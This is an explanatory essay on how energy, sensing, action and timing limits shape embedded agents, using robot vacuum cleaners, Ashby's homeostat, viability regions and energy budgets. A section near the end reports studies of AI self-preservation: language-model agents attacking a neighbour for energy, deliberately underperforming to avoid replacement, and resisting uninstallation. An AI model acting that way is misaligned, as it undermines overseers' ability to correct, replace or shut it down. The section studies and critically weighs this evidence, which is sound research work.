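# How limits of energy, sensing, action and timing shape the behaviour of embedded agents

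## What an embedded adaptive agent is

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it senses, models and acts on. Every animal is one, and so is every physical robot. Researchers in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), economics, zoology, robotics and the theory of artificial intelligence study such agents. They broadly share the working assumption that much of what an agent does follows from how much energy it has, what it can sense, what it can move, and how quickly it can respond.

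A robot vacuum cleaner runs into all four limits in an ordinary evening. Energy is the most basic, because the robot can do nothing without it. *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* (Wawerla and Vaughan, 2008) gives figures for a comparable machine, a small robot on an iRobot Create base. Its battery holds about 2.8 ampere-hours and driving draws about 2 amperes, so a full charge lasts about 84 minutes if the robot only drives. In the paper's simulation, the robot drew 4 amperes while working and charged at 2, so 84 minutes of charging allows at most 42 minutes of work. Dirt keeps building up while the robot charges. *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a textbook chapter by Pfeifer and Scheier, describes a can-collecting robot that spends so long at its charger that it can never catch up with the cans.

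The cleaner has few sensors, and its bumper switch closes in the same way for a chair leg, a wall and a sleeping dog. Its effectors, the parts through which it changes its surroundings, are two wheels, a brush and a fan, so it cannot open a door even if it senses dirt on the other side. It must also react in time. If it rolls at 30 centimetres a second and its wheels stop a fifth of a second after a downward-looking sensor stops detecting the floor, it travels another six centimetres. If the sensor is only four centimetres ahead of the wheels, the robot falls down the stairs. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that a correct estimate that arrives too late may be useless for control. It adds that physical systems generally cannot be reset easily and exactly. The fallen robot, for example, stays at the bottom of the stairs until someone moves it.

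Easing one limit can also tighten another. A cleaning robot that drives more slowly has more time to stop, but its computer and sensors draw current for longer, so it uses more charge per square metre cleaned.

Researchers use "adaptive" in two ways. Here, an agent is adaptive if it changes its behaviour in ways that keep its essential variables, such as stored energy, within the limits it needs to keep working. A robot vacuum cleaner that heads for its dock when its charge runs low is adaptive in this sense, even if its program never changes. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses "adapt" in a more demanding sense, in which an agent keeps learning because the world is too large to learn once and for all.

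### The agent outside its world and the agent inside it

Standard decision theory starts from a different picture. It lists the available actions, attaches a value $f(a)$ to each action $a$, and picks the action with the highest value:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} f(a).$$

This assumes that such an $f$ exists, meaning that the world works like a device that takes the agent's action and returns a result. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains what is wrong with this assumption using two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her decision is an event in that world, and her memory is a small part of it.

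AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a good model of Alexei. It considers every program $q$ that could be producing its observations and rewards and gives each one the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Simpler worlds therefore get more weight. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it. Orseau and Ring (2012) observe in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that a real agent built to this specification would compute forever and never act.

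*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a second difficulty with AIXI, which more computing power would not solve. AIXI's guarantees assume that the true environment is among the environments it considers, which are those whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. An environment that contains another AIXI falls outside that class, so the guarantees no longer apply. Alexei does not face this problem because his game contains no other agent like him.

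Demski and Garrabrant name four differences between Emmy's situation and Alexei's:

- An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels: the dust that a vacuum cleaner stirs up can settle on its own sensor window.
- It is smaller than its environment, so it cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself, which raises the question of whether a given change really is an improvement.
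- It consists of parts like those of its environment, so it has to reckon with trouble from within as well as from outside.

They warn against treating the items on the list as separate. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of the agent, which makes it unclear where the agent's output channel ends.

None of the four deals with limits on energy or time. Demski and Garrabrant wanted a theory of reasoning, so the omission matters little for their purpose, but it is a serious gap for someone trying to explain why a robot turned back halfway across a room. Orseau and Ring had already partly filled this gap by defining an embedded agent in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are inside the environment, which can alter or destroy them, but an outside computer of unlimited power still does the agent's computing. In the second, the environment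 does the computing as well, so it determines how much computation the agent gets, and the definition needs no separate limit on thinking time.

One of their examples is an agent made of cells in the Game of Life, a grid where each cell's next value depends on the cells around it. The agent scores 1 for every step that a certain pattern, its "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns called gliders can come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting program is the one that keeps the heart intact for the longest expected time, and it may have to detect and dodge gliders to do so.

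Much of the textbook account of an agent still holds when the agent is part of its environment, under a condition that Lewandowski and colleagues state exactly. They too treat the agent as a finite region of a computational world, with the Game of Life as their example. Suppose that every cell outside the region that can influence its internal state over the next $k$ steps is one of its input cells. They prove that the region then behaves just like a textbook agent, which receives observations, updates an internal state and sends actions to an environment that it can only partly see. The world around the agent has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent is. The condition gets harder to meet as $k$ grows, because influences from further away have time to arrive.

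What counts as an input to an embedded agent seems to depend on the time span considered. Over a second or two, the only inputs to a robot vacuum cleaner that matter come through its bumper, floor sensor and battery gauge. Over a year, wear, dust and tampering affect it by other routes. The terms "observation" and "action" are therefore usable for embedded agents, provided that the analyst remembers the time span for which they hold. For most purposes, the vacuum cleaner's plastic case is an adequate boundary, but *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) treats the boundary as something to derive, so that picking out an agent from the surrounding physics becomes an optimisation problem.

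### Limits inside the skin

Where we draw the boundary between an agent and its environment affects what counts as a limit. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), noted that every model of choice divides its quantities into those the chooser controls and those the chooser must take as fixed. He assigned the first group to the organism and the second to its environment, and concluded that part of "the environment" may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". His examples were top speed and computing capacity. A hare choosing an escape route cannot decide to run at twice its top speed or to move the river, and both facts limit its available routes in the same way. Simon (1953) had already made this point, using the top-speed example, in a draft with the same title.

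What stays fixed depends on who is choosing and over what period. The program running a robot vacuum cleaner cannot change the size of the battery any more than it can change the floor plan, but an engineer working on next year's model can choose a different battery. McFarland takes the engineer's view in *The point of view of a zoologist*, arguing that the availability of the resources a robot needs to stay viable should shape the design of its sensors and motors. Some agents can also change their own capacities while they run, as when a cleaner switches off its camera to save charge. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) splits every action into a part that changes the world and a part that changes the agent's own capacities, and it attaches a penalty to observing, computing and acting.

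Simon's way of counting works well for the choice of a single action but less well for a long series of actions, because an agent's behaviour changes its internal limits in a way that it does not change external ones such as the river. For example, how a robot charges its battery tonight affects how much the battery can hold next year.

### Lineage

The tradition began with two robot "tortoises" that the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter showed the press in December 1949. Each had one light sensor, one touch contact and two motors, and the second, Elsie, had a hutch with a battery charger. Holland reconstructs how they worked in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), and thinks that somebody almost certainly disabled the steering for the newsreel shot in which Elsie drives straight home. W. Ross Ashby, who belonged to the same cybernetic dining club as Walter, published *Design for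 a Brain* in 1952, and Simon's paper followed in 1955. In 1961 the psychologist Masanao Toda proposed the fungus-eater, an imaginary robot that mines uranium on a distant planet and lives on wild fungi. McFarland and Emmet Spier analysed the work-and-refuel cycles of self-sufficient robots in 1997. Later theorists, Orseau and Ring in 2012 and Demski and Garrabrant in 2019, wrote more about computation than about fuel. Several works from 2025 and 2026 return to physical limits. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026), for example, starts from the premise that any agent that can physically exist has finite memory, a finite rate of computing with finite energy use, and a finite channel to its surroundings.

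### The working vocabulary

The *state* of a system is everything about it at a given moment that bears on what happens next. The world has a state $X_t$ at time $t$, most of it hidden from the agent, and the agent has an internal state $S_t$, which includes its memory. In a simplified version of the notation in *Artificial Agency Program*, one turn of the loop between them looks like this:

$$O_t \sim p(\cdot \mid X_t), \quad S_t \sim p(\cdot \mid S_{t-1}, O_t), \quad U_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid S_t), \quad X_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid X_t, U_t).$$

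The sign $\sim$ means that the quantity on the left is random, with probabilities that depend on the quantities after the bar. The world produces an observation $O_t$, which changes the agent's internal state. The internal state leads to an action $U_t$, which helps determine the next state of the world.

The *behaviour rule*, or policy, $\pi$ gives the agent's action for each internal state and observation. Toda and Miyamae (1967), in *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game*, work out the best such rule for a fungus-eater, a robot that travels along a chain of junctions. Its internal state consists of the fuel in its stomach and the distance left before its fixed life ends. At each junction, with probability $p$, one branch holds a fungus and the other a lump of uranium, and the robot can take only one branch. A fungus supplies fuel for $a$ units of distance, so a robot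 that eats at every opportunity gains $pa$ units of fuel, on average, for every unit it burns. If $pa$ is below one, the robot burns fuel faster than it can replace it, and the best rule is to take the uranium every time. If $pa$ is above one, the robot should eat until its fuel will last about as long as its life, then collect only uranium. Survival has no value of its own in this game, so the robot eats only when eating leads to more uranium.

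An agent has *feedback* when its sensors detect the effects of its actions and those effects influence its later actions. A cleaning robot that replays a recorded route has no feedback, but one that turns when its bumper closes has some, so it can cope with a chair that was not there yesterday.

*Energy* is the capacity to do work, and *power* is the rate at which an agent uses or gains it. One watt is one joule per second. If the battery in Wawerla and Vaughan's robot delivers 14.4 volts, its capacity of 2.8 ampere-hours equals about 40 watt-hours, or 145,000 joules, and driving at 2 amperes takes about 29 watts. A robot can fail because it runs out of energy, but it can also have plenty left and lack the power to climb onto a thick rug.

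Sensing has a currency of its own. A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so finding out which of eight equally likely spots is dirty takes three bits. *Entropy* extends the measure to answers that are not equally likely:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

The entropy of $X$ is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. A bumper that is closed in one reading out of a hundred has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits per reading, because it is nearly always open. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* points out that a higher-entropy representation inside the agent needs more memory to store and more energy to process.

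*Mutual information* measures how far an observation reduces uncertainty about the world:

$$I(X;O) = H(X) - H(X \mid O),$$

where $H(X \mid O)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after the observation. Take a cleaner that has to find out whether the dirt is in the left or the right half of a room, with even odds. A perfect sensor supplies one bit. A sensor that gives the wrong side one time in ten supplies about 0.53 bits, which is a good deal less than the "90 per cent accurate" on its packaging might suggest.

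An analyst can use these terms to study an embedded agent in a definite order. The first step is to identify what the agent must preserve, since the analyst needs this to tell which limits matter. The analyst then examines the energy budget, the sensors, the effectors and the delays one at a time, before working out which behaviour rule does best when all of them apply at once. The agent's own reasoning comes after that, because it uses the same energy and time and has to work without a complete model of a world that includes the agent. Finally, the analyst changes one of the limits and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

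## Deciding what the agent must keep within limits

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) worked out what an agent must preserve by comparing live animals with dead ones. Matter and energy do not distinguish the two, he observed, because both outlast the animal. He looked for the difference in a small set of measurable quantities that have to stay within limits, which he called the animal's *essential variables*. A man's systolic blood pressure is one, because a drop from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 soon kills him, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one changes nothing important.

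Essential variables are also closely linked, so a large change in one soon affects the others. If a rat's pulse falls to zero, its breathing soon stops, its body cools to room temperature and bacteria multiply in its tissues. An observer can therefore test whether a variable is essential, without any prior theory of the animal, by pushing it well away from its usual value and watching what happens. The variable is essential if the disturbance grows until the animal has turned into something very different, and not essential if the disturbance fades. Ashby expected this test to give only a rough ranking. For a robot vacuum cleaner, battery charge would rank near the top, since at zero charge the wheels, sensors and program all stop. Motor temperature would rank lower. Dirt on the floor would rank low, even though the robot's purpose is to remove it.

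Ashby defined adaptive behaviour as behaviour that keeps these variables within their limits. He rejected defining it as responding "correctly to a stimulus", because "correctly" then means only what the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do. His own definition covers a wide range of behaviour. When blood glucose falls below about 0.07 per cent, adrenaline makes the liver release more glucose, and a growing appetite leads the animal to eat. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, while a thirsty antelope has to find a river, travel to it and get down to the water, but both are regulating the water in their blood. The definition is harder to apply to people. Ashby asked whether the soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, admitted that the question was hard, and said that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures.

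### Ultrastability and the homeostat

Ashby wanted to explain how an animal acquires adaptive responses that, unlike shivering, are not inborn. A kitten meeting its first fire may sniff at it, stalk it or walk almost into it. An experienced cat sits where the fire keeps its skin comfortably warm, and moves when the fire flares up or burns low.

His explanation, *ultrastability*, uses two feedback loops. The first runs from the agent's actions through its surroundings back to its senses. The agent's responses depend on internal settings, such as the strength and direction of the connection between a sensor and a muscle. These settings stay fixed while the essential variables are within their limits. When a variable leaves its limits, the second loop keeps changing the settings at random until the variable returns. The agent then keeps the settings that brought it back.

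Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, describes a robot that had evolved in simulation to approach a light. Its essential variables were the activity levels of its artificial neurons. Swapping its left and right sensors pushed those levels out of bounds, which triggered changes in its neural connections. Eventually, the robot approached the light again.

Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test the principle. Each of its four units had a pivoted magnet on top, whose angle represented an essential variable. Each unit sent a current proportional to its magnet's deflection to the other three, where it passed through coils that pushed on their magnets. The push depended on the current's direction through the coil and on how much of it got through. A stepping switch with 25 positions controlled these settings in each unit, so the four switches together offered $25^4 =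 390{,}625$ combinations. When a magnet swung past about 45 degrees, a relay closed, and the unit's switch kept stepping until the magnet came back. The switch took its positions in order, but Ashby had set their values from a table of random numbers, so they bore no relation to whatever had gone wrong.

He then took a single unit that fed back on itself and reversed the connection, which drove the magnet past its limit. The first new switch position happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before the fourth worked. With two units, he reversed the effect of the first on the second. The switch then reached a position that reversed the effect of the second on the first, which compensated for the fault. In another trial he joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of while building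 the machine. The system became unstable, reached new settings, and became unstable again when he removed the fibre. These were short searches on one, two or three units, and they don't establish how long a search would take when many variables must settle at once.

Ashby compared the homeostat with an aircraft autopilot. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, an ordinary autopilot makes every small roll worse and never stops doing so. A homeostat would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll passed the limit, it would try other settings until it found one that levelled the aircraft. The drawback is that it changes its settings only after a variable has gone outside its limits.

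Di Paolo questions the whole framework on this point. If a variable is essential, the agent should die when that variable leaves its limits, and if the agent survives, it is unclear in what sense the variable was essential. A designer can avoid this problem by setting two limits, a warning limit that triggers a change and a fatal limit beyond it. The homeostat had only the warning limit, since nothing broke at 45 degrees.

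A more basic complaint is that Ashby chose the 45 degrees himself. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, argue that a system which cannot build and maintain itself has only the goals its designer gave it, however flexibly it pursues them. The limits on a rat's pulse come from what its tissues need to stay alive, but no comparable need set the limit on the relay's angle. The philosopher Stefano Franchi went further and read Ashby's work as a picture of living things as passive, "sleeping" machines. *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* (2013) replies that an organism must be continually active to stay within its limits.

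The complaint seems right about whose goals the homeostat had. It matters less for predicting behaviour, since a magnet responds to its relay in the same way whoever chose the threshold. For a working robot, it means the designer should be able to say what stops working when a variable crosses its limit.

### The viable region

Even with a well-chosen limit on each variable, an agent can be certain to fail before it crosses any of them. Take a robot at distance $x$ from its charger, with $E$ units of energy in its battery, which uses $c$ units for every metre it drives. The robot stops at $E = 0$, which is the obvious limit for its energy. Driving to the charger takes $cx$ units, so once $E$ falls below $cx$ the robot can no longer reach it, even though the battery is not yet empty and all the robot's parts work.

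Wawerla and Vaughan's robot draws 29 watts, so driving at 30 centimetres a second uses about 100 joules a metre. If the robot is 200 metres from its charger in a large warehouse, it needs 20,000 joules to get back. With 15,000 joules left, its gauge would still show about 10 per cent of a full charge, but the robot would stop 50 metres short of the charger.

The *viable region* is the set of states from which at least one behaviour rule keeps every essential variable within its limits. Here it consists of the states with $E \geq cx$. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, give the general definition under the name "viability kernel". Let $Z_t$ be the joint state of the agent and its world at time $t$, and let $F$ be the set of failure states. Then

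$$V = \{\, z : \text{some rule } \pi \text{ gives } P(Z_t \notin F \mid Z_0 = z, \pi) = 1 \text{ for every } t \geq 1 \,\}.$$

In their setting, where there are finitely many states and actions have deterministic effects, every state outside $V$ leads to failure in finite time, whatever the agent does.

The word "some" in the definition matters because a robot can be in the viable region and still be heading for failure under the rule it actually follows. Suppose it is programmed to turn round when the gauge reads 5 per cent, or about 7,250 joules, which is enough for roughly 72 metres. If the robot is 150 metres out at that point, it will be stranded, although turning earlier would have saved it. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, study agents whose behaviour is already fixed in this way. They divide the states within the limits into those from which the agent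 eventually dies and those from which it never does. (Their "viability region" is broader than the viable region described here, because it includes all the states within the limits, even those that lead to death.) They also distinguish dying, a process the agent goes through while still alive, from death, the moment when it crosses the boundary. The robot with 15,000 joules, 200 metres out, is dying in their sense.

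The robot has fewer safe options as its spare energy, $E - cx$, falls. Each metre it drives away from the charger uses $c$ units and adds $c$ units to the energy needed to return, so its spare energy falls by $2c$. Driving back leaves the spare energy unchanged, because the stored energy and the energy needed to return fall by the same amount. On a full charge of 145,000 joules, the robot can therefore go about 725 metres out and still return. At that distance, its only safe option is to drive straight back, because any detour would leave it with too little energy to reach the charger.

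Massiani and colleagues treat the number of safe actions left as a measure of how robust a state is. In one of their simulations, an agent had to walk along a cliff to reach a target. When they also rewarded it for varying its actions, its usual path moved away from the edge. The agent took longer to arrive, but random errors in its movements were less likely to send it over the cliff.

Engineers can write the requirement to return to the charging station in time into a robot's controller. *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (2023) does this with control barrier functions, which measure how far the robot is from breaking a rule and restrict its commands as that distance shrinks. The controller keeps a path back to the station and moves a target point along it towards the station as the robot's energy runs down. The robot follows this point and, under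 stated conditions on its speed and power use, arrives before it has spent its energy allowance.

Since $x$ is the length of a usable path, the viable region depends on the building as well as on the battery. If somebody shuts a door and the way home becomes 100 metres longer, a robot with less than 10,000 joules to spare can no longer get back, even though nothing about the robot has changed.

### Drawing the boundary and defining failure

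So far we have counted the battery as part of the robot. Ashby thought such decisions were partly arbitrary. When a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, we can count the arm as part of the man or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. We can make the same choice about a sculptor's chisel, or about the bones in his arm if the agent under study is his nervous system. The choice mattered little to Ashby because he always analysed the agent and its environment as one system, and moving the line between them does not change what the whole system does.

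Where the analyst draws the boundary between agent and environment affects what counts as the agent's survival. If the agent is the vacuum cleaner's program, the battery, wheels and sensors all belong to its environment, and a backup copy on the manufacturer's server may survive a fall down the stairs. If the agent is the whole machine, the fall may end it. The boundary also affects how the analyst treats a dirty lens on a floor sensor. If the sensor is a fixed channel into the agent, the dirt is a source of noise. If the sensor is part of the agent's body, the condition of the lens is another variable to keep within limits, and the robot has a reason to find someone to clean it.

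In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) let events in the environment change the whole agent, including its sensors, actuators and behaviour rule. They suggest simulating this by, for example, blurring the agent's eyesight as its energy runs down or weakening its motors with wear. They call an agent vulnerable to the extent that such changes make it more likely to reach a state from which it can do nothing further.

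The analyst also chooses whether that state is final. In much of reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, failure ends an episode and the simulator resets the agent to the start. Christov-Moore and colleagues reserve the word "mortal" for agents that nobody resets. McShaffrey and Beer represent death by deleting the agent's variables from the model, which then continues with the environment alone. Massiani and colleagues also allow failure to be temporary, in which case a failed state can belong to the viable region, provided that some action leads from it to safety.

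The choice can greatly change the best behaviour. Suppose a risky route saves a cleaning robot ten minutes. If its owner always rescues it, and each rescue takes up two hours of working time, the risk is worth taking if the chance of getting stuck is below about one in twelve. If nobody will come and the robot has 1,000 working hours left, the chance has to be below about one in 6,000. A robot that learned its habits in a simulator with easy resets may take risks that are not worth taking on a real staircase.

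### From mortality to care

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that mortality is useful to agents, and that agents which can be damaged and die will come to generalise better and care for others. They name their two starting conditions with phrases from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. "Being-in-the-world" means that the agent is part of its environment, and "being-towards-death" means that it drifts towards a terminal state unless it works against the drift.

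Christov-Moore and colleagues say that such an agent needs a drive to maintain itself. Over a long period, the best way to satisfy that drive is to keep many future options open and under control, which researchers measure as empowerment. Habits that fit one situation are not enough to do this in a changing world, so the agent has to learn how causes work, and that knowledge carries over to new situations. Other agents matter because they can open up options or close them off, so helping a reliable partner stay capable helps protect the agent's own future. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an embedded agent has no fixed boundary and can come to treat anything it can predict and coordinate with, including another agent, as part of itself.

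The first step is weaker than it looks because an agent that can die may not mind dying. Toda and Miyamae's fungus-eater, for instance, does best to ignore food when food is too scarce. Natural selection gives animals a drive to survive because animals without one leave fewer descendants. A robot gets such a drive only if its designer or training supplies it, or if surviving helps it achieve another goal.

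The step to care also depends on circumstances, since on this account a partner is worth keeping alive when the agent expects to need it. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents may gain in the short run by restricting others, but argue that this is often a mistake in the long run. Their argument is plausible for two robots that must lift a beam together, but much less obvious for two that share one charger.

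Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents, each with an energy level that was either high or low. At each step, a high level had a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low. Only one agent, the "possessor", could reach the food, and it could either eat the food or pass it to its partner. The possessor learned by homeostatic reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for bringing its internal variables closer to their preferred values.

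Yoshida and Man compared a possessor that could see its partner's energy level with one whose own drive included the partner's need:

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}.$$

An agent that had food rarely passed it on when it could only see its partner's need. When its own drive included the partner's need, it shared food, and both agents lasted for long runs. When it could also see that need, it learned to pass food when the partner needed it most. The main result held in two further simulations where the agents moved around.

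Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same pattern with a different controller. Access to the partner's state alone changed nothing, but agents with coupled drives fetched food, carried it to their partners and handed it over. Switching off the coupling stopped the helping. When both agents burned energy faster, even coupled agents did not reliably rescue their partners.

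Christov-Moore and colleagues cite Yoshida and Man's result as support, and it does show that self-regulating agents can help one another. But the agents helped because the experimenters had added a term to the drive. Without that term, having their own needs and a clear view of a partner's needs was not enough to make them help. The simulation also did not include mortality in the strict sense, since the run ended and the environment reset if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row.

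The evidence that mortality makes agents generalise is even weaker. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite simulated agents that do better when internal body states help select their behaviour, and others that explore freely when well fed and go straight to food when low on energy. Both results are about managing needs. To show that mortality causes generalisation, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with and without permanent failure, then compare them in worlds new to both.

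### When the drive to survive turns against others

A drive to survive can also make an agent fight for the last of the food or resist being switched off. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that their agents might resist shutdown or correction, but argue that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction more readily because they share our priorities. Neither claim has experimental support. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues instead that a general AI agent with a drive to preserve itself may be especially dangerous, and that well-meaning people may supply that drive because they want a more human-like companion. Leaving the drive out may not be enough either, because staying on helps an agent achieve almost any other goal, such as cleaning a floor.

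Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used language models to control simulated agents that lost energy at every step and died when it reached zero. The prompts described the world and the possible actions but did not ask the models to survive. In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food available. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in 83.3 per cent of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent.

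In another test, the agents had instructions to fetch treasure that lay beyond lethal poison. GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100 per cent on a safe route to 33.3 per cent, while GPT-4.1 and two other models still obeyed every time. All these figures are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per condition, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Still, the agents behaved very differently when faced with the same risk of death. Their earlier training and the prompt's description of the simulation evidently influenced their behaviour more than that risk did.

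Evidence about shutdown has a similar weakness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies of self-preservation and rated the case only weakly plausible, because both relied on artificial crises that made the agent's goal very prominent. *SurvAIval* (2026) used matched pairs of scenarios, which makes the causes easier to separate. Some agents acted to protect themselves, giving deliberately wrong answers on a short test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence.

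Others acted to protect someone else. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Concern for others, which Christov-Moore and colleagues hope will make mortal agents trustworthy, can be a reason to resist being switched off.

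## Drawing up the energy budget

An energy budget lists the energy an agent stores, takes in and uses. The agent may store energy in a battery, a fuel tank or body fat, and it uses energy to move, sense and compute. The budget also includes a reserve for unexpected problems, such as a shut door or an inaccurate fuel gauge.

Energy income varies most from one agent to another. A docked robot draws a steady current from the mains. *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* (Wawerla, 2010) describes Hyperion, a solar-powered robot whose panels were set at fixed angles, so its planner had to choose routes that kept them facing the sun. It covered 9.1 kilometres in 24 hours of Arctic summer. For sewers and deep water, where sunlight doesn't reach, *Artificial symbiosis in EcoBots* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2009) proposes robots that use microbial fuel cells to turn plant or insect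 matter into electricity.

### A duty cycle

A robot might have a 100 watt-hour battery and keep 10 watt-hours in reserve. It draws 20 watts whenever it is away from its charger, needs 0.1 hours to travel each way, and charges at 40 watts net. The 90 usable watt-hours last 4.5 hours. Travel takes 0.2 of those hours and leaves 4.3 for work. Recharging takes 2.25 hours, so a full cycle lasts 6.75 hours and the robot works for about 64 per cent of the time.

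In general, if $U$ is the usable energy, $P$ the power drawn while away, $C$ the net charging power and $\tau$ the travel time each way, then

$$\text{share of time working} = \frac{U/P - 2\tau}{U/P + U/C}.$$

The formula makes it easy to change one entry at a time:

| Change to the robot | Hours away | Hours working | Hours charging | Share working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.25 | 64% |
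| Another 10 W for sensing and computing | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.25 | 53% |
| Battery of 200 Wh | 9.5 | 9.3 | 4.75 | 65% |
| Charging at 80 W | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 76% |
| Work site 0.5 h away | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 52% |
| No reserve | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 64% |

Doubling the battery hardly raises the share of time the robot spends working, because the robot has to replace every watt-hour it uses. However large the battery, the share cannot rise above $C/(C+P)$, which is two thirds here. A faster charger raises the share far more. Keeping the reserve lowers the share by only about a third of a percentage point and provides half an hour of driving, which may be enough to keep the robot in its viable region when its usual way home is blocked.

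The extra 10 watts for sensing and computing are a large drain by comparison. They are worthwhile only if they make each working hour at least 19 per cent more productive. The table's figures also depend on the new equipment being off while the robot charges. If it stays on, net charging power drops to 30 watts and the share of time working falls to 47 per cent.

### What information costs

The computing entry in the budget has a physical lower limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat, where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules.

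Real agents use far more energy. In 1998 Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson estimated how much energy signals use in the blowfly's eye, counting in molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier. Sending one bit across a synapse took about 10,000 molecules, and a bit in a photoreceptor took between one and ten million. In 2014 the engineer Mark Horowitz reported that fetching 64 bits from main memory took 1.3 to 2.6 nanojoules on chips of an older generation. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor from 2022, performs about $10^{15}$ sixteen-bit operations a second on 700 watts at its rated peak.

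| Process | Joules per bit | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit at room temperature, physical minimum | $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ | 1 |
| Blowfly synapse | $8 \times 10^{-16}$ | 300 thousand |
| Blowfly photoreceptor | $8 \times 10^{-14}$ to $8 \times 10^{-13}$ | 30 to 300 million |
| Arithmetic on an H100 | $4 \times 10^{-14}$ | 15 million |
| Fetch from main memory, 2014 figures | $2$ to $4 \times 10^{-11}$ | 7 to 14 billion |

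These figures are not strictly comparable, since Landauer's minimum is for erasing a bit, the blowfly figures are for transmitting one, and the machine figures divide the energy of an operation by the number of bits it handles. The gaps between them are so wide that this matters little. Landauer's minimum also assumes that the erasure proceeds very slowly, and an agent that has to react in time to avoid a collision cannot wait that long.

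For a robot's budget, the memory figure is probably the most useful. A small black-and-white camera (640 by 480 pixels, 8 bits each, 30 frames a second) produces about 74 million bits a second, and fetching all of them from memory once takes under two thousandths of a watt. If a neural network with a billion 8-bit weights examines every frame, and the processor fetches every weight from memory each time, fetching the weights takes nearly 5 watts, about half of the extra 10 watts in the table above. Newer memory uses several times less energy per bit, but fetching the weights still takes far more energy than fetching the picture. Landauer's minimum for erasing the same number of bits is less than a billionth of a watt, so no robot on the market is anywhere near the physical limit.

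### A tortoise that was meant to get hungry

Once an analyst has the entries, the next question is how an agent decides to stop working and refuel. Grey Walter designed his tortoises to do this without a fuel gauge.

In Holland's account of the circuit, two valves (vacuum tubes) amplified the signal from the tortoise's light sensor, one after the other. The signal from a moderate light needed both stages of amplification to stop the steering motor, and the tortoise then drove towards the light. A bright light produced a signal strong enough to trip a relay after the first stage alone, which restarted the steering motor at half speed and turned the tortoise away.

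Walter put a 20-watt lamp in the hutch with the battery charger. With a fresh battery, the lamp counted as bright and repelled the tortoise. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers' gain fell until the lamp could no longer trip the first relay. The tortoise would then run up to the lamp and into the hutch, where the charging system held it still until the battery was full. The gain would then be high again, so the lamp would repel the tortoise and it would leave.

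The scheme is elegant because the quantity that the tortoise has to regulate also directly changes its behaviour, but it is unclear whether it ever worked. Long-exposure photographs, with a candle on Elsie's back tracing her path, show her entering the hutch. They don't show the state of her battery, so they can't confirm that its charge guided her there. A typed commentary that seems to describe these photographs calls the behaviour "simple goal-seeking" and doesn't mention hunger.

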